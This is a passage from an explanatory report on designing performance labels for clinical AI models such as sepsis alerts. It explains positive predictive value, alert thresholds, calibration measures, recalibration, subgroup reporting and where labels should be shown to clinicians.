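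The same study also shows that the formula can be wrong when sensitivity and specificity differ between groups of patients. Among patients under 34, only 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, so the formula predicts a PPV of about 3% using the overall sensitivity and specificity. The actual PPV was 23%, because the model hardly ever flagged young patients without sepsis. For patients over 69, the formula predicts about 27%, but the actual PPV was 14%. Older patients without sepsis presumably have more abnormal vital signs and blood results for other reasons, so the model flags them more often.

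Wong and colleagues' table shows the same pattern. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's prevalence but a lower PPV, because its specificity was much lower. The formula can therefore show that a PPV from one group of patients may be badly wrong for another. It can also give a provisional estimate, but the hospital still has to measure the real figure on its own patients.

### When the hospital alerts at a different threshold

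The two fixed points in Duke's table make models easier to compare, but they usually describe two different thresholds, and the hospital may well alert at a third. In the invented example, both columns happen to describe the same threshold because the PPV is 20% where the sensitivity is 60%.

Suppose the invented hospital, worried about the 200 missed patients, lowers the threshold until the model catches 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis. The number of alerts rises to 3,200, so only one in eight (12.5%) is now right, but the label still gives a PPV of 20%. Nurses who believed the label would trust each alert too much at first, and might later decide that the model had broken.

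The choice of 60% sensitivity is arbitrary. For a sepsis tool, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting the PPV at 90% sensitivity, which would normally give a much lower PPV for the same model. The 60% in the column heading is also easy to confuse with the alert threshold. Sepsis Watch alerts when a patient's score passes 60%, but that threshold is unrelated to the 60% sensitivity.

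Copying a threshold from another hospital doesn't solve the problem. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point, according to Tuttle and colleagues. With the versions that Wong and colleagues tested, a threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, probably with a PPV below the 25% in the table. (The score isn't a probability either, so a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% risk.)

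Adding a row for the threshold in use would correct the label. The row should give the score that triggers an alert, the sensitivity and PPV at that score, the number of alerts per day, and the dates of the test. The hospital can fill it in by running the model silently and counting how many flagged and unflagged patients turned out to have sepsis. If it can't do that yet, it can ask the developer for the sensitivity and specificity at the score it plans to use, calculate the PPV using its own prevalence, and mark the result as an estimate. An AUC, or a PPV from another threshold, isn't enough for this calculation. Whoever changes the threshold later should update the row at the same time.

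The committee that chooses the threshold needs to see several options, such as those in the 2016 study's table. Lowering the threshold there from a 5% predicted risk to 3.6% raised sensitivity from 76.4% to 80.1% and false alerts from about 9.6 a day to 12. Bedoya and colleagues started from the staff's workload instead. At three alarms an hour, or 72 a day, Deep Sepsis would catch 10.5 of the 17.9 sepsis cases in an average day, so about one alarm in seven would be correct.

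How many false alerts staff will tolerate depends partly on whether they asked for the information. *Machine learning-based prediction of low-value care for hospitalized patients* contrasts prompts that software "pushes" to clinicians with laboratory results that clinicians request. A doctor who orders a test has committed to reading the result, but one who gets unrequested alerts may quickly become annoyed if most of them are wrong. This is a good reason to put the PPV first on a label for an alerting model.

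### What counts as one alert

Even at a fixed threshold, the PPV depends on whether researchers assess each hospital stay as a whole or hour by hour. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, and found a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Then they checked each stay hour by hour to see whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis within the next eight. The PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

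They argue that counting by stay overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, this method uses only the scores from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, so the model has little time to flag them wrongly. But the hourly method depends on the researchers' choice of time windows, and it treats an alert as false if sepsis develops nine hours later.

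The number of alerts staff would have to evaluate to find one case of sepsis depends heavily on the time window. In Wong and colleagues' figures, it is between 24 and 69, depending on the health system, if a correct alert means sepsis within four hours, and between four and eight if it means sepsis at any later point in the stay. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor immediately needs the shorter window, while a team keeping a list of patients to watch can use the longer one. The label should therefore state both the unit and the window, for example "per alert, sepsis within 4 hours".

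Hospitals often mute repeat alerts, which can also change performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms muted later, useful alerts. So if a hospital mutes alerts, it should measure performance with muting on.

A model's PPV also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that one model's PPV was 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9% under three common definitions of sepsis. A hospital comparing two labels should check that both use the same definition.

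### Counts or percentages

Many clinicians misunderstand figures of this kind. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies. In 13 of them, researchers recorded how many participants could use the prevalence and the test's accuracy to work out the chance of disease after a test result. For a positive result, this chance is the PPV. The share who got it right ranged from 0% to 61%, and the usual mistake was an overestimate. Clinicians may not realize they misunderstand these figures. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but only one could define any of them when interviewed.

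*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, a 2024 trial report, describes two common errors, confusing PPV with sensitivity and ignoring prevalence. Duke's table makes the first error easy because one column is headed "PPV @ Sensitivity of 60%". A nurse who took the 60% as the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis would overestimate a true PPV of 20% threefold.

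One remedy is to use *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people out of a realistic total. In an example from Whiting and colleagues, 10 out of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the other 990, 99 also have a positive mammogram. These counts make it fairly easy to see that only 8 of the 107 women with positive results have cancer. Five studies in the review, three of them randomized trials, found that people estimated more accurately from counts like these than from probabilities.

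Counts don't make the calculation easy for everyone, though. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 randomized trial with medical and psychology students, 36.2% of responses gave the correct PPV with natural frequencies, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios, another way of presenting a test's accuracy. Almost two-thirds of the answers were still wrong with natural frequencies, so the label's author should do the arithmetic and print the result. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* also distinguishes between giving people the information needed to calculate a predictive value and giving them the value itself.

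The studies mainly tested whether people could calculate the PPV, which Duke's table already prints, so most of this evidence doesn't directly show that "of 100 alerts, 20 are right" works better on a label than "PPV 20%". The count still seems the better choice, because it makes clear that the 100 are alerts, not patients with sepsis, and adds only a few words.

For the invented hospital, the label could read, "Of 100 alerts, 20 are right. Of 100 patients with sepsis, the model misses 40." It could add that 200 of the 8,500 patients without an alert have sepsis, or about 2 in 100, compared with 5 in 100 of all admissions. Patients without an alert are less likely to have sepsis but may still have it, so a doctor who is worried about one of them should not be reassured by the lack of an alert.

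### Subgroups and small numbers

Duke's table has no rows for subgroups, and an average can hide large differences between them. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups, but not across ages. It flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, its AUC was 0.87, slightly above the overall figure, but it caught only 35% of sepsis cases. It ranked young patients well, but most of those with sepsis scored below the threshold that the hospitals would use for everyone. A subgroup table of AUCs alone would not have shown this. A short warning on the first page would be enough: "Misses about two in three sepsis cases in patients under 34."

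That warning is based on very few patients, however. Only 54 of the youngest group's stays involved sepsis, and the model caught 19 of them. A 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 24% to 49%. The model is almost certainly worse at catching sepsis in young patients than in patients overall, but it could be missing anywhere from about half to three-quarters of their cases.

Small hospitals have this problem with their main figures too. If a hospital has had 20 sepsis cases since it installed the model and the model caught 12, the sensitivity is 60%, with a confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. Wong and colleagues had 1,345 cases at the University of Michigan, and their interval was 57% to 62%. Both labels would show 60%. Printing "12 of 20" beside the percentage would show clinicians how little evidence there is, even if they don't understand confidence intervals.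 If a group has had only three or four cases, it's probably better to print "too few cases to tell" than a percentage.

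## Measuring calibration and showing it to clinicians

Sendak and colleagues criticized the AUC partly because it doesn't measure calibration. But Duke's template has no column for calibration, and the notes under the example label in the 2020 paper mention no measure of it. So when a screen shows "20%", the clinician can't tell from the label whether about 20 in 100 such patients have the outcome.

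A careful reader can sometimes deduce that a model is badly calibrated. For example, the PPV at Sepsis Watch's 60% threshold was 20%, but with well-calibrated scores it would have been at least 60%. Read as probabilities, the flagged patients' scores were at least three times too high (assuming both figures refer to the same period). However, few clinicians will do this calculation during a shift, and a model can pass this check and still be badly calibrated.

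Miscalibration can do more damage than a slightly lower AUC. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from two million UK patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771, and a version of the Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while the Framingham model overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore nearly double the number of men treated.

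### Four measures of one invented model

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 of its own patients and sorts them into three bands by predicted risk. In the table, an event is a patient who had the outcome. The expected number of events in each band is the number of patients multiplied by their average predicted risk.

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed share |
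|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 12 | 2% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 30 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 134 | 67 | 6.7% |

The ranking is sound because the outcome is more common in each higher band. The AUC, calculated from the three bands alone, is about 0.76. But in every band the model predicts twice as many events as occurred.

The simplest measure of this is the observed-to-expected ratio, or O:E ratio:

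O:E = observed events / sum of all predicted risks = 67 / 134 = 0.5

The ideal O:E ratio is 1, and a value below 1 means that the predicted risks are too high. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.64, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference from 1. Predicted risks can also be too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women. The O:E ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Some researchers report the inverse ratio. *Development and External Validation of a Home-based Risk Prediction Model* gives an expected-to-observed ratio of 0.82 for a model that predicts menopause, which also means that the predictions were too low. A label should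 therefore say in words whether the predictions are too high or too low.

The O:E ratio does not show errors that cancel out. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its O:E ratio was almost perfect, at 1.01, but the model overestimated the risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%.

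The calibration intercept and the calibration slope can reveal more. Both use log-odds, a scale on which statisticians can add and multiply without getting risks below 0% or above 100%. The log-odds of a risk p are ln[p / (1 − p)], which gives −1.39 for a risk of 20% and 0 for a risk of 50%. Statisticians fit two equations to the hospital's data:

log-odds of observed risk = a + log-odds of predicted risk

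log-odds of observed risk = b + S × log-odds of predicted risk

In the first equation, a is the calibration intercept. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall. In the second, S is the slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high-risk patients' predictions too high and low-risk patients' too low. If everyone in a band has the band's average risk, the invented model has an intercept of about −0.89 and a slope of about 0.88. The interval for the slope is roughly 0.65 to 1.10, so the data are compatible with a slope of 1.

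Riley and colleagues' heart attack model had a slope of 0.72, which shows the problem that the O:E ratio did not show. Their second example, a model for breast cancer recurrence, had a reasonable slope of 1.10 but an O:E ratio of 1.27. Even a model with a good intercept and slope can be poorly calibrated, because its predictions can be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

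A hospital can't tell from disease prevalence whether a model's predictions will be too high or too low. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a model for blocked heart arteries that researchers developed in patients with a disease prevalence of 31% and then tested in Innsbruck, where prevalence was 44%. Its predictions there were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), although the higher prevalence might have suggested they would be too low.

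A calibration plot covers the whole range of predictions, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of events on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The invented model's three points fall on a line half as steep. In its top band, there were 25 events in 100 patients, and the interval runs from about 17% to 34%, well below the 50% risk shown on the screen.

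A plot with only a few points can still hide errors between and beyond them. Riley and colleagues plotted ten equal groups of heart attack patients, and nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. The tenth group's predictions averaged about 40%, so the plot had no points above that, where the predictions were worst. They recommend a smooth curve fitted to all the individual patients, with a confidence interval and a histogram of the predictions underneath. The 2019 paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for such a curve. The invented hospital has only 67 patients with the outcome, so it could defensibly report just the intercept and slope.

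Machine learning researchers often reduce the plot to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between predicted risk and observed share, weighted by the number of patients in each band:

ECE = sum over bands of (patients in band / all patients) × |observed share − average predicted risk|

For the invented model this gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

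This number is probably the worst of the four for a label. It is the same whether predictions are too high or too low by a given amount. It also looks reassuringly small for rare outcomes. If a model gives everyone a 2% risk when the true figure is 1%, it predicts twice the true risk, yet its ECE is only 0.01. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that estimates based on bands can miss some kinds of miscalibration and are highly sensitive to choices such as the number of bands. In the extreme case, a developer who puts all patients into one band gets an ECE of zero whenever the O:E ratio is 1.

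None of the four measures can show that a model is useful. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 6.7% would have an O:E ratio of 1 and an ECE of zero, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide which patients to worry about.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report

Hospitals often have to fill in a label from published studies, so it matters what those studies contain. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist with one of 27 items for studies of prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Several items concern calibration. Researchers should:

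- specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate performance, and why;
- give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups;
- describe any recalibration, and the model's performance afterwards;
- state whether the output is a probability or a category, and how they chose any thresholds;
- explain any special handling of rare outcomes, and any recalibration that followed.

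The last item is there because developers sometimes train a model on roughly equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome. A model trained this way will usually give risk estimates that are far too high on an ordinary ward unless someone corrects them.

The checklist's glossary recommends a calibration plot with a smooth curve. But the item on measures mentions calibration only as an example, alongside discrimination and clinical utility, and Collins and colleagues point out that they do not prescribe how to evaluate a model. On a strict reading, researchers who measured only the AUC could satisfy the item by listing it. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of guidance by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, is firmer and includes a calibration plot among four things that are essential to report.

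*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, found that only 31 of 69 studies (45%) reported any calibration measure. Its table of leading models lists Hosmer–Lemeshow test p-values of 0.31 and 0.43 beside the words "well calibrated". Van Calster and colleagues call this test outdated. A high p-value may only mean that the study was small, and it doesn't measure the size or direction of an error. A hospital that finds only this test in a paper should treat the model's calibration as unknown.

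### Recalibrating instead of warning

The invented hospital could warn clinicians that the model's risk scores are twice what they should be, or it could correct the scores. Correcting them is usually better, because a warning relies on every clinician remembering to halve every score, and those who haven't read the label won't know to do so.

The smallest correction adds a constant to the log-odds. To turn a 20% risk into 10%, the hospital adds −0.81, which moves the log-odds from −1.39 to −2.20. The same shift doesn't exactly halve other risks. It turns 50%, whose log-odds are 0, into about 31% instead of the observed 25%.

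Fitting the intercept to all three bands gives a slightly larger shift, −0.89, which makes the total number of predicted events match the number observed. The hospital could also correct the slope, which statisticians call logistic recalibration and machine learning researchers call Platt scaling.

| Risk shown now | Observed share | After a shift of −0.81 | After a shift of −0.89 | After correcting intercept and slope |
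|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 29% | 26% |

The extra adjustment in the last column gives the best fit, but may be fitting chance variation, because the top band has only 25 events and both 31% and 29% lie within its interval of 17% to 34%. In the menopause study the slope was 1.03, so the researchers corrected only the baseline risk and left the predictor weights unchanged. A larger hospital with a worse slope might refit the whole model, as the researchers in Innsbruck did with data on 4,888 patients.

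Correcting the intercept or the slope doesn't change the AUC, but it can greatly change the alerts. Suppose the invented hospital alerts at a risk of 20% or more. Before the correction, the model flags the 400 patients in the top two bands, of whom 55 have the outcome. Afterwards, it flags only the 100 patients in the top band, of whom 25 have the outcome. The PPV rises from 14% to 25%, but the sensitivity falls from 82% to 37%. If staff were happy with the old alerts, the hospital has to lower the threshold to about 9% when it makes the correction. Recalibrating ADNEX had the opposite effect. Its risks had been too low, so at a fixed threshold the sensitivity rose and the PPV fell.

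A warning is the better choice when the vendor won't let the hospital alter the scores, when the hospital has too few events to estimate a correction, or when the error doesn't affect any decision. Riley and colleagues point out that their heart attack model was accurate for risks between 5% and 10%, where doctors are likely to be deciding about treatment. Its worst errors were above 30%, and doctors would probably treat a patient as high-risk whether the true figure was 30% or 50%. Errors near the decision threshold are more serious. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, says that a model with a high AUC, poor calibration and no net benefit (a measure that weighs useful interventions against needless ones) is not ready for use without further work.

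Treatment can also make a good model look miscalibrated. If clinicians respond to high scores and prevent half of the events, the O:E ratio falls to about 0.5 even though the predictions were right. If the hospital then halved the predicted risks, it would switch off the alerts that had helped. Conversely, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model can be well calibrated after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. With an inpatient-death model, for example, a high score might lead doctors to treat a patient less intensively, and the resulting death would count as a correct prediction. Measuring calibration on data from a period when staff couldn't see the scores avoids both problems.

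Calibration has to be corrected locally because it can vary widely between settings. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports tests of COVID-19 models in several countries. One model had an average ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) of 1.32, but the plausible range for a new, similar setting ran from 0.35 to 4.99. The true risk there could therefore be anywhere from about a third to five times the predicted risk.

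The hospital should also remove the old warning on the day it corrects the model. Otherwise, clinicians who have learned to halve the score will read a correct 10% as 5%.

### A sentence, a table or a plot

If the hospital can't correct the model, its label could include this sentence:

"Of 100 patients shown a risk near 20%, about 10 had the outcome here."

A clinician can understand this wording without knowing what calibration is. It starts from what is on the screen, and "here" shows that the figure is local. But it covers only one level of risk, so the label's author should choose the level at which clinicians usually make a decision. Because the invented model shows double the real risk in every band, a shorter version would also work: "The real risk here is about half the risk shown." That would be wrong for the heart attack model, which needs something like "Accurate up to about 15%.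 Above 20%, the real risk is lower than the risk shown."

A small table covers the whole range and has room for the counts:

| Risk shown | Patients here who had the outcome | Out of 100 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% | 12 of 600 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| About 20% | 30 of 300 | 10 (7 to 14) |
| About 50% | 25 of 100 | 25 (17 to 34) |

According to *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an on-screen tool for exploring calibration, this kind of table came first, and the standard diagram directly translates it into a line. The line adds little for three bands, but with thousands of patients it can reveal a bend that three rows would miss. A committee deciding whether to adopt or correct a model therefore needs the plot.

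Most evidence on what clinicians can use comes from studies of related problems. *Development and Usability of ADappt* describes a tool that estimates the risk of dementia. Clinicians in its focus group preferred percentages to a risk table or bar chart, which they couldn't take in at a glance. They also asked for confidence intervals and information about how the models perform, and the designers added a link to the publication. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians and AI experts suggested performance graphs and uncertainty bands as ways to make results meaningful. They wanted simple information first, with the option to see deeper explanations.

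*Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* tested five ways of showing patients' test scores to Dutch and Norwegian clinicians, who used them to judge probabilities. Most overestimated the probability. A quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the possible values, reduced the errors modestly, even though the format was new to the clinicians and came with minimal instructions. An unfamiliar graphic may therefore still help. But the clinicians were interpreting uncertainty in a test score, not checking whether a model's predicted risks were accurate, and they had no other tasks competing for their attention.

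None of these studies compared a calibration sentence with a table or a plot. For now, the sentence seems the best choice for the first page because it takes one line and can be understood without knowing how to read a graph. The table can go below it or on the second page, and the plot can go to the committee.

### Subgroups

Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel between groups. Suppose 300 patients have a predicted risk of 20%, and 60 of them have the outcome. If half of the patients are over 65 and 45 of the 60 events occur in this half, the true risks are 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. The calibration plot for all patients would lie exactly on the diagonal, but the label's sentence would understate the risk for older patients and overstate it for younger ones.

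Riley and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting calibration for key subgroups. Small subgroups can look worse calibrated than they are, as Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 25% risk. By chance, the observed share will usually be a few points above or below 25%. Measures like the ECE ignore the sign of each gap, so positive and negative gaps add up instead of canceling. Chance alone produces an average error of about 3.5 percentage points with 100 patients and about 1.1 with 1,000.

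They demonstrated this with data from a large trial of heart attack treatments. One fixed, well-calibrated model had an average error of 13.0 per thousand when they tested it on samples of 500 patients, and 4.4 per thousand on samples of 32,000. A perfect model would have scored about 12.0 in the smaller samples. Their most effective correction reduced the 13.0 to 6.7, which is still too high. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that comparisons between ethnic groups are especially prone to this problem, because one group may be more than ten times smaller than another. A hospital could wrongly conclude that a model is unfair to a minority when the groups differ only in their number of patients.

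The opposite mistake is to dismiss every bad result in a small group as chance. As with sensitivity, printing the counts helps. If the model predicts 10 events in a subgroup and 5 occur, the interval for the O:E ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.2. The label could print "expected 10, observed 5; too few to be sure", and the hospital could keep counting events.

If a subgroup's error is large and certain, the hospital can recalibrate the model for that group separately, and TRIPOD+AI recommends that researchers report any such recalibration. Two patients with the same test results will then get different risk estimates because they belong to different groups. Few people would object to this when the groups are based on age, but when they are based on race, the hospital should make the decision openly and record it on the label.

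### Tools that show only an alert

Some tools show an alert but never a percentage. A nurse using one of them has no risk estimate to misread and needs only the PPV, but calibration still matters to the people who chose the alert threshold.

A hospital may have chosen its alert threshold by weighing harms. As Van Calster and colleagues explain for ADNEX, performing advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In general, using a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t) / t needless interventions for each useful one, or four at a threshold of 20%. But if the model's estimates are twice the true risk, a patient who just reaches that 20% threshold has a true risk of 10%, so the hospital is accepting up to nine. The staff who respond to the alerts cannot notice this, so the hospital's committee should check the calibration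 near the threshold before it approves the tool.

Other tools show a number that isn't a probability, like Epic's sepsis score. The label can translate it with the same table as before, using ranges of scores instead of risks in the first column and giving the share of patients with sepsis in each range. This would show clinicians how the likelihood of sepsis differs between a score just above the threshold and one far above it, which a single PPV cannot do.

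### The average and the individual patient

Everything on a label describes groups of patients. The figure "10 (7 to 14)" means that the hospital is fairly sure the *average* risk among patients shown 20% is between 7% and 14%. A clinician could easily misread this as the range for an individual patient. Two patients can both have a score of 20% even though one has a full set of blood results and the other has almost none.

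Some models estimate uncertainty separately for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Ghimpău, Timar and colleagues, 2026) describes CLL-TIM, which combines 28 algorithms to predict whether someone with this leukemia will have a severe infection or need treatment within two years. It also gives each patient's risk factors and an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. These estimates change with every patient, so they have to appear beside the score and can't be on the label. The label can explain what they mean and state whether anyone has checked that the uncertain predictions are wrong more often.

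Clinicians may not respond to these estimates as designers hope. *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that clinicians' trust stayed low throughout, although the researchers had expected it to vary with the model's stated uncertainty. The clinicians knew that the data were sparse, and they checked each prediction against their own reading of the few inputs. The paper concludes that good calibration isn't enough, and that a trustworthy model is one that is uncertain when the clinician is. That standard is incomplete, because a model that was uncertain only when clinicians were would never alert them to a case they wrongly thought was easy.

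### Language-model tools that give no probability

A tool that drafts notes or describes X-rays usually produces text without a risk estimate, so a hospital has no predicted percentages to compare with outcomes. The hospital can instead measure how often the tool's statements are correct.

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) does this for models that take an image and answer in words. The researchers used separate statistical methods to estimate, across institutions, the chance that a model's finding would agree with a reference reading. They then sorted the findings into ten bands by estimated reliability and calculated the ECE, as for a risk model. Because the ECE depends on the bands, they also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for a correct finding and 0 for a wrong one). When the two measures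 favored different methods, the researchers went by the Brier score.

When the researchers reran some of the methods with a newer version of the same statistical software, the estimated calibration error changed by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could turn a good result into a useless one. The changes were largest at the smallest budgets, presumably meaning the fewest checked examples.

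For a label, simple counts are probably safer than an elaborate estimate. A hospital could have its radiologists check a sample of the tool's reports and print a result such as "Of 100 reports that reported a collapsed lung, radiologists here agreed with 80." The label also needs a separate count for reports of a normal lung, because a tool can be reliable for one finding and not the other. A single accuracy figure across all findings would mostly reflect the common, easy ones.

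If the tool describes findings as "probable" or "possible", the hospital can count how often each word turns out to be right. If "probable" findings are correct no more often than "possible" ones, the distinction is meaningless and the label should warn clinicians to ignore it. A percentage the tool gives when asked how sure it is also remains untested until someone has compared it with results.

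*Artificial intelligence-based prognostic modeling in temporomandibular disorders and chronic orofacial pain* (Al-Harthy, 2026) mentions TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for language models, as an extension of TRIPOD+AI. No calibration figure covers what a tool leaves out. If a draft summary omits a patient's allergy, there is no statement to mark as right or wrong. A hospital can find such omissions only by comparing the drafts with the full records, and the label should report their number separately.

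## Putting the label where clinicians work and keeping it current

These figures help only if clinicians can find the label and it still describes the model in use. Sendak and colleagues suggested putting the label in the health record, the software that shows the score, an online registry, or some combination of these, but did not choose among them.

### Four places and a text message

Everyone who responds to an alert sees it, but it has room for only a line or two. A 500-word page takes about two minutes to read. At three alarms an hour, the rate Duke's team considered for Deep Sepsis, staff who read the page every time would spend almost two and a half hours a day on it. The alert should therefore contain only what matters every time, such as the model's name and "Of 100 alerts, 20 are right". It could also show a warning that applies to the particular patient, for example when the patient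 has already had one episode of sepsis.

A link beside the score can open the label's whole first page without slowing down people who don't need it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, and half of the 14 wanted explanations that were simple, concise and optional. They were discussing explanations of individual predictions, which a label doesn't give, but they would read a label under the same time pressure. The weakness of a link is that people have to want to open it. A doctor who wrongly believes that the model reads all the clinical notes has no reason to check. (How often clinicians open labels in routine care is a separate question.)

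An online registry, like the one to which CHAI has moved its model card examples, suits a committee comparing products. It works poorly as a nurse's only source for the label, because the nurse would have to leave the patient's record and know which model and version to search for. But a registry is a good place to keep the master copy and earlier versions. If the hospital displays the label everywhere else from that master copy, every display will show the same text.

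Training sessions allow more time than a warning on a label to explain why a model that predicts death can't choose patients for intensive care. One clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a Dutch study by Simone Mingels and colleagues, suggested that doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day. However, a temporary nurse on a night shift will have missed the session, and those who attended will remember the version they learned about, even if the model has since changed.

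The text message that Sendak and colleagues worried about is the hardest case. "Please review bed 12 for possible sepsis" could come from a colleague who has examined the patient or from software that has processed some blood results. A doctor who takes it for a colleague's judgment will probably give it too much weight, and won't look for a label because nothing suggests that there is one. No link or registry can fix this, so the message itself has to identify the model:

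"Automated alert from the sepsis model, bed 12. About 1 in 5 of these alerts is right. Tap for details."

A nurse who phones a physician about a high score also has to mention that a model raised the alert and how often its alerts are right.

A hospital could divide the material like this:

| Place | What to put there | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alert or text message | The model's name, how often its alerts are right, and any warning that applies to this patient | The nurse or doctor who responds |
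| One click from the score | The first page of the label | Clinicians who are unsure about a score |
| A further click | Training data, every performance row, the calibration plot | Interested clinicians and the committee |
| Registry | The master copy, old versions and a list of changes | The committee and other hospitals |
| Training session | The reasons for the main warnings, with practice cases | New users |

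*Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes a similar arrangement, with a first level that someone with a sixth-grade reading level can understand and clinical and technical details available separately. That label is also for patients, but a plain first level would help a tired doctor too.

### What Dutch clinicians made of three formats

Between August and November 2024, Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians all worked in academic or specialized hospitals, in fields such as oncology, gastroenterology and cardiology. Five of them had used prediction models. One researcher described a model from a public repository in three formats: a model card, a model facts label and a summary based on the TRIPOD+AI checklist. All participants saw the formats in the same order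 and commented on each before seeing the next.

The participants liked the first page of the label best and the model card least. One clinician thought the label was fine for applying a model in the clinic but would choose the TRIPOD summary for background. The summary felt familiar because it resembled a journal article, although some clinicians said they might as well read the article.

Their main complaint was that the label left out the size and make-up of the training data. They wanted to know how many patients the data covered, whom the developers had excluded, and how the different kinds of patient were balanced, so that they could compare their own patients with the training population. One asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes would suit a patient at the next stage.

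The size of a model's training set is a weak guide to its performance compared with a test on the hospital's own patients, although clinicians associated large training sets with good performance. It is more useful to know which patients were excluded from the training data. The label can give both the size and the exclusions on one line, for example: "Trained on 12,400 adults, 610 with sepsis; no pregnant patients."

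The clinicians had seen the AUC before but found it hard to use. One could work out what such measures meant each time but couldn't tell whether a given value was good. Several wanted sensitivity and specificity at a threshold that matters for treatment, or counts of false positives and false negatives. They also wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to act on. Performance figures alone can't determine that, but a committee that has weighed missed cases against needless treatment could print its conclusion, for example that it accepts four false alerts for each true one.

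Many of the clinicians were curious about AI but expected that they or their colleagues would have no time to study a model. They wanted brief information first, with links or pop-up explanations on demand. One doubted that people would look at references much. The Duke label links to some of its evidence, so anything that could change a decision has to be on the label itself.

The AI experts criticized the limitations sections in all such documents, saying developers often fill them in too vaguely. They admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limits are critical. They proposed writing the warnings with clinicians and looking for misuse during practice sessions, before the model goes live.

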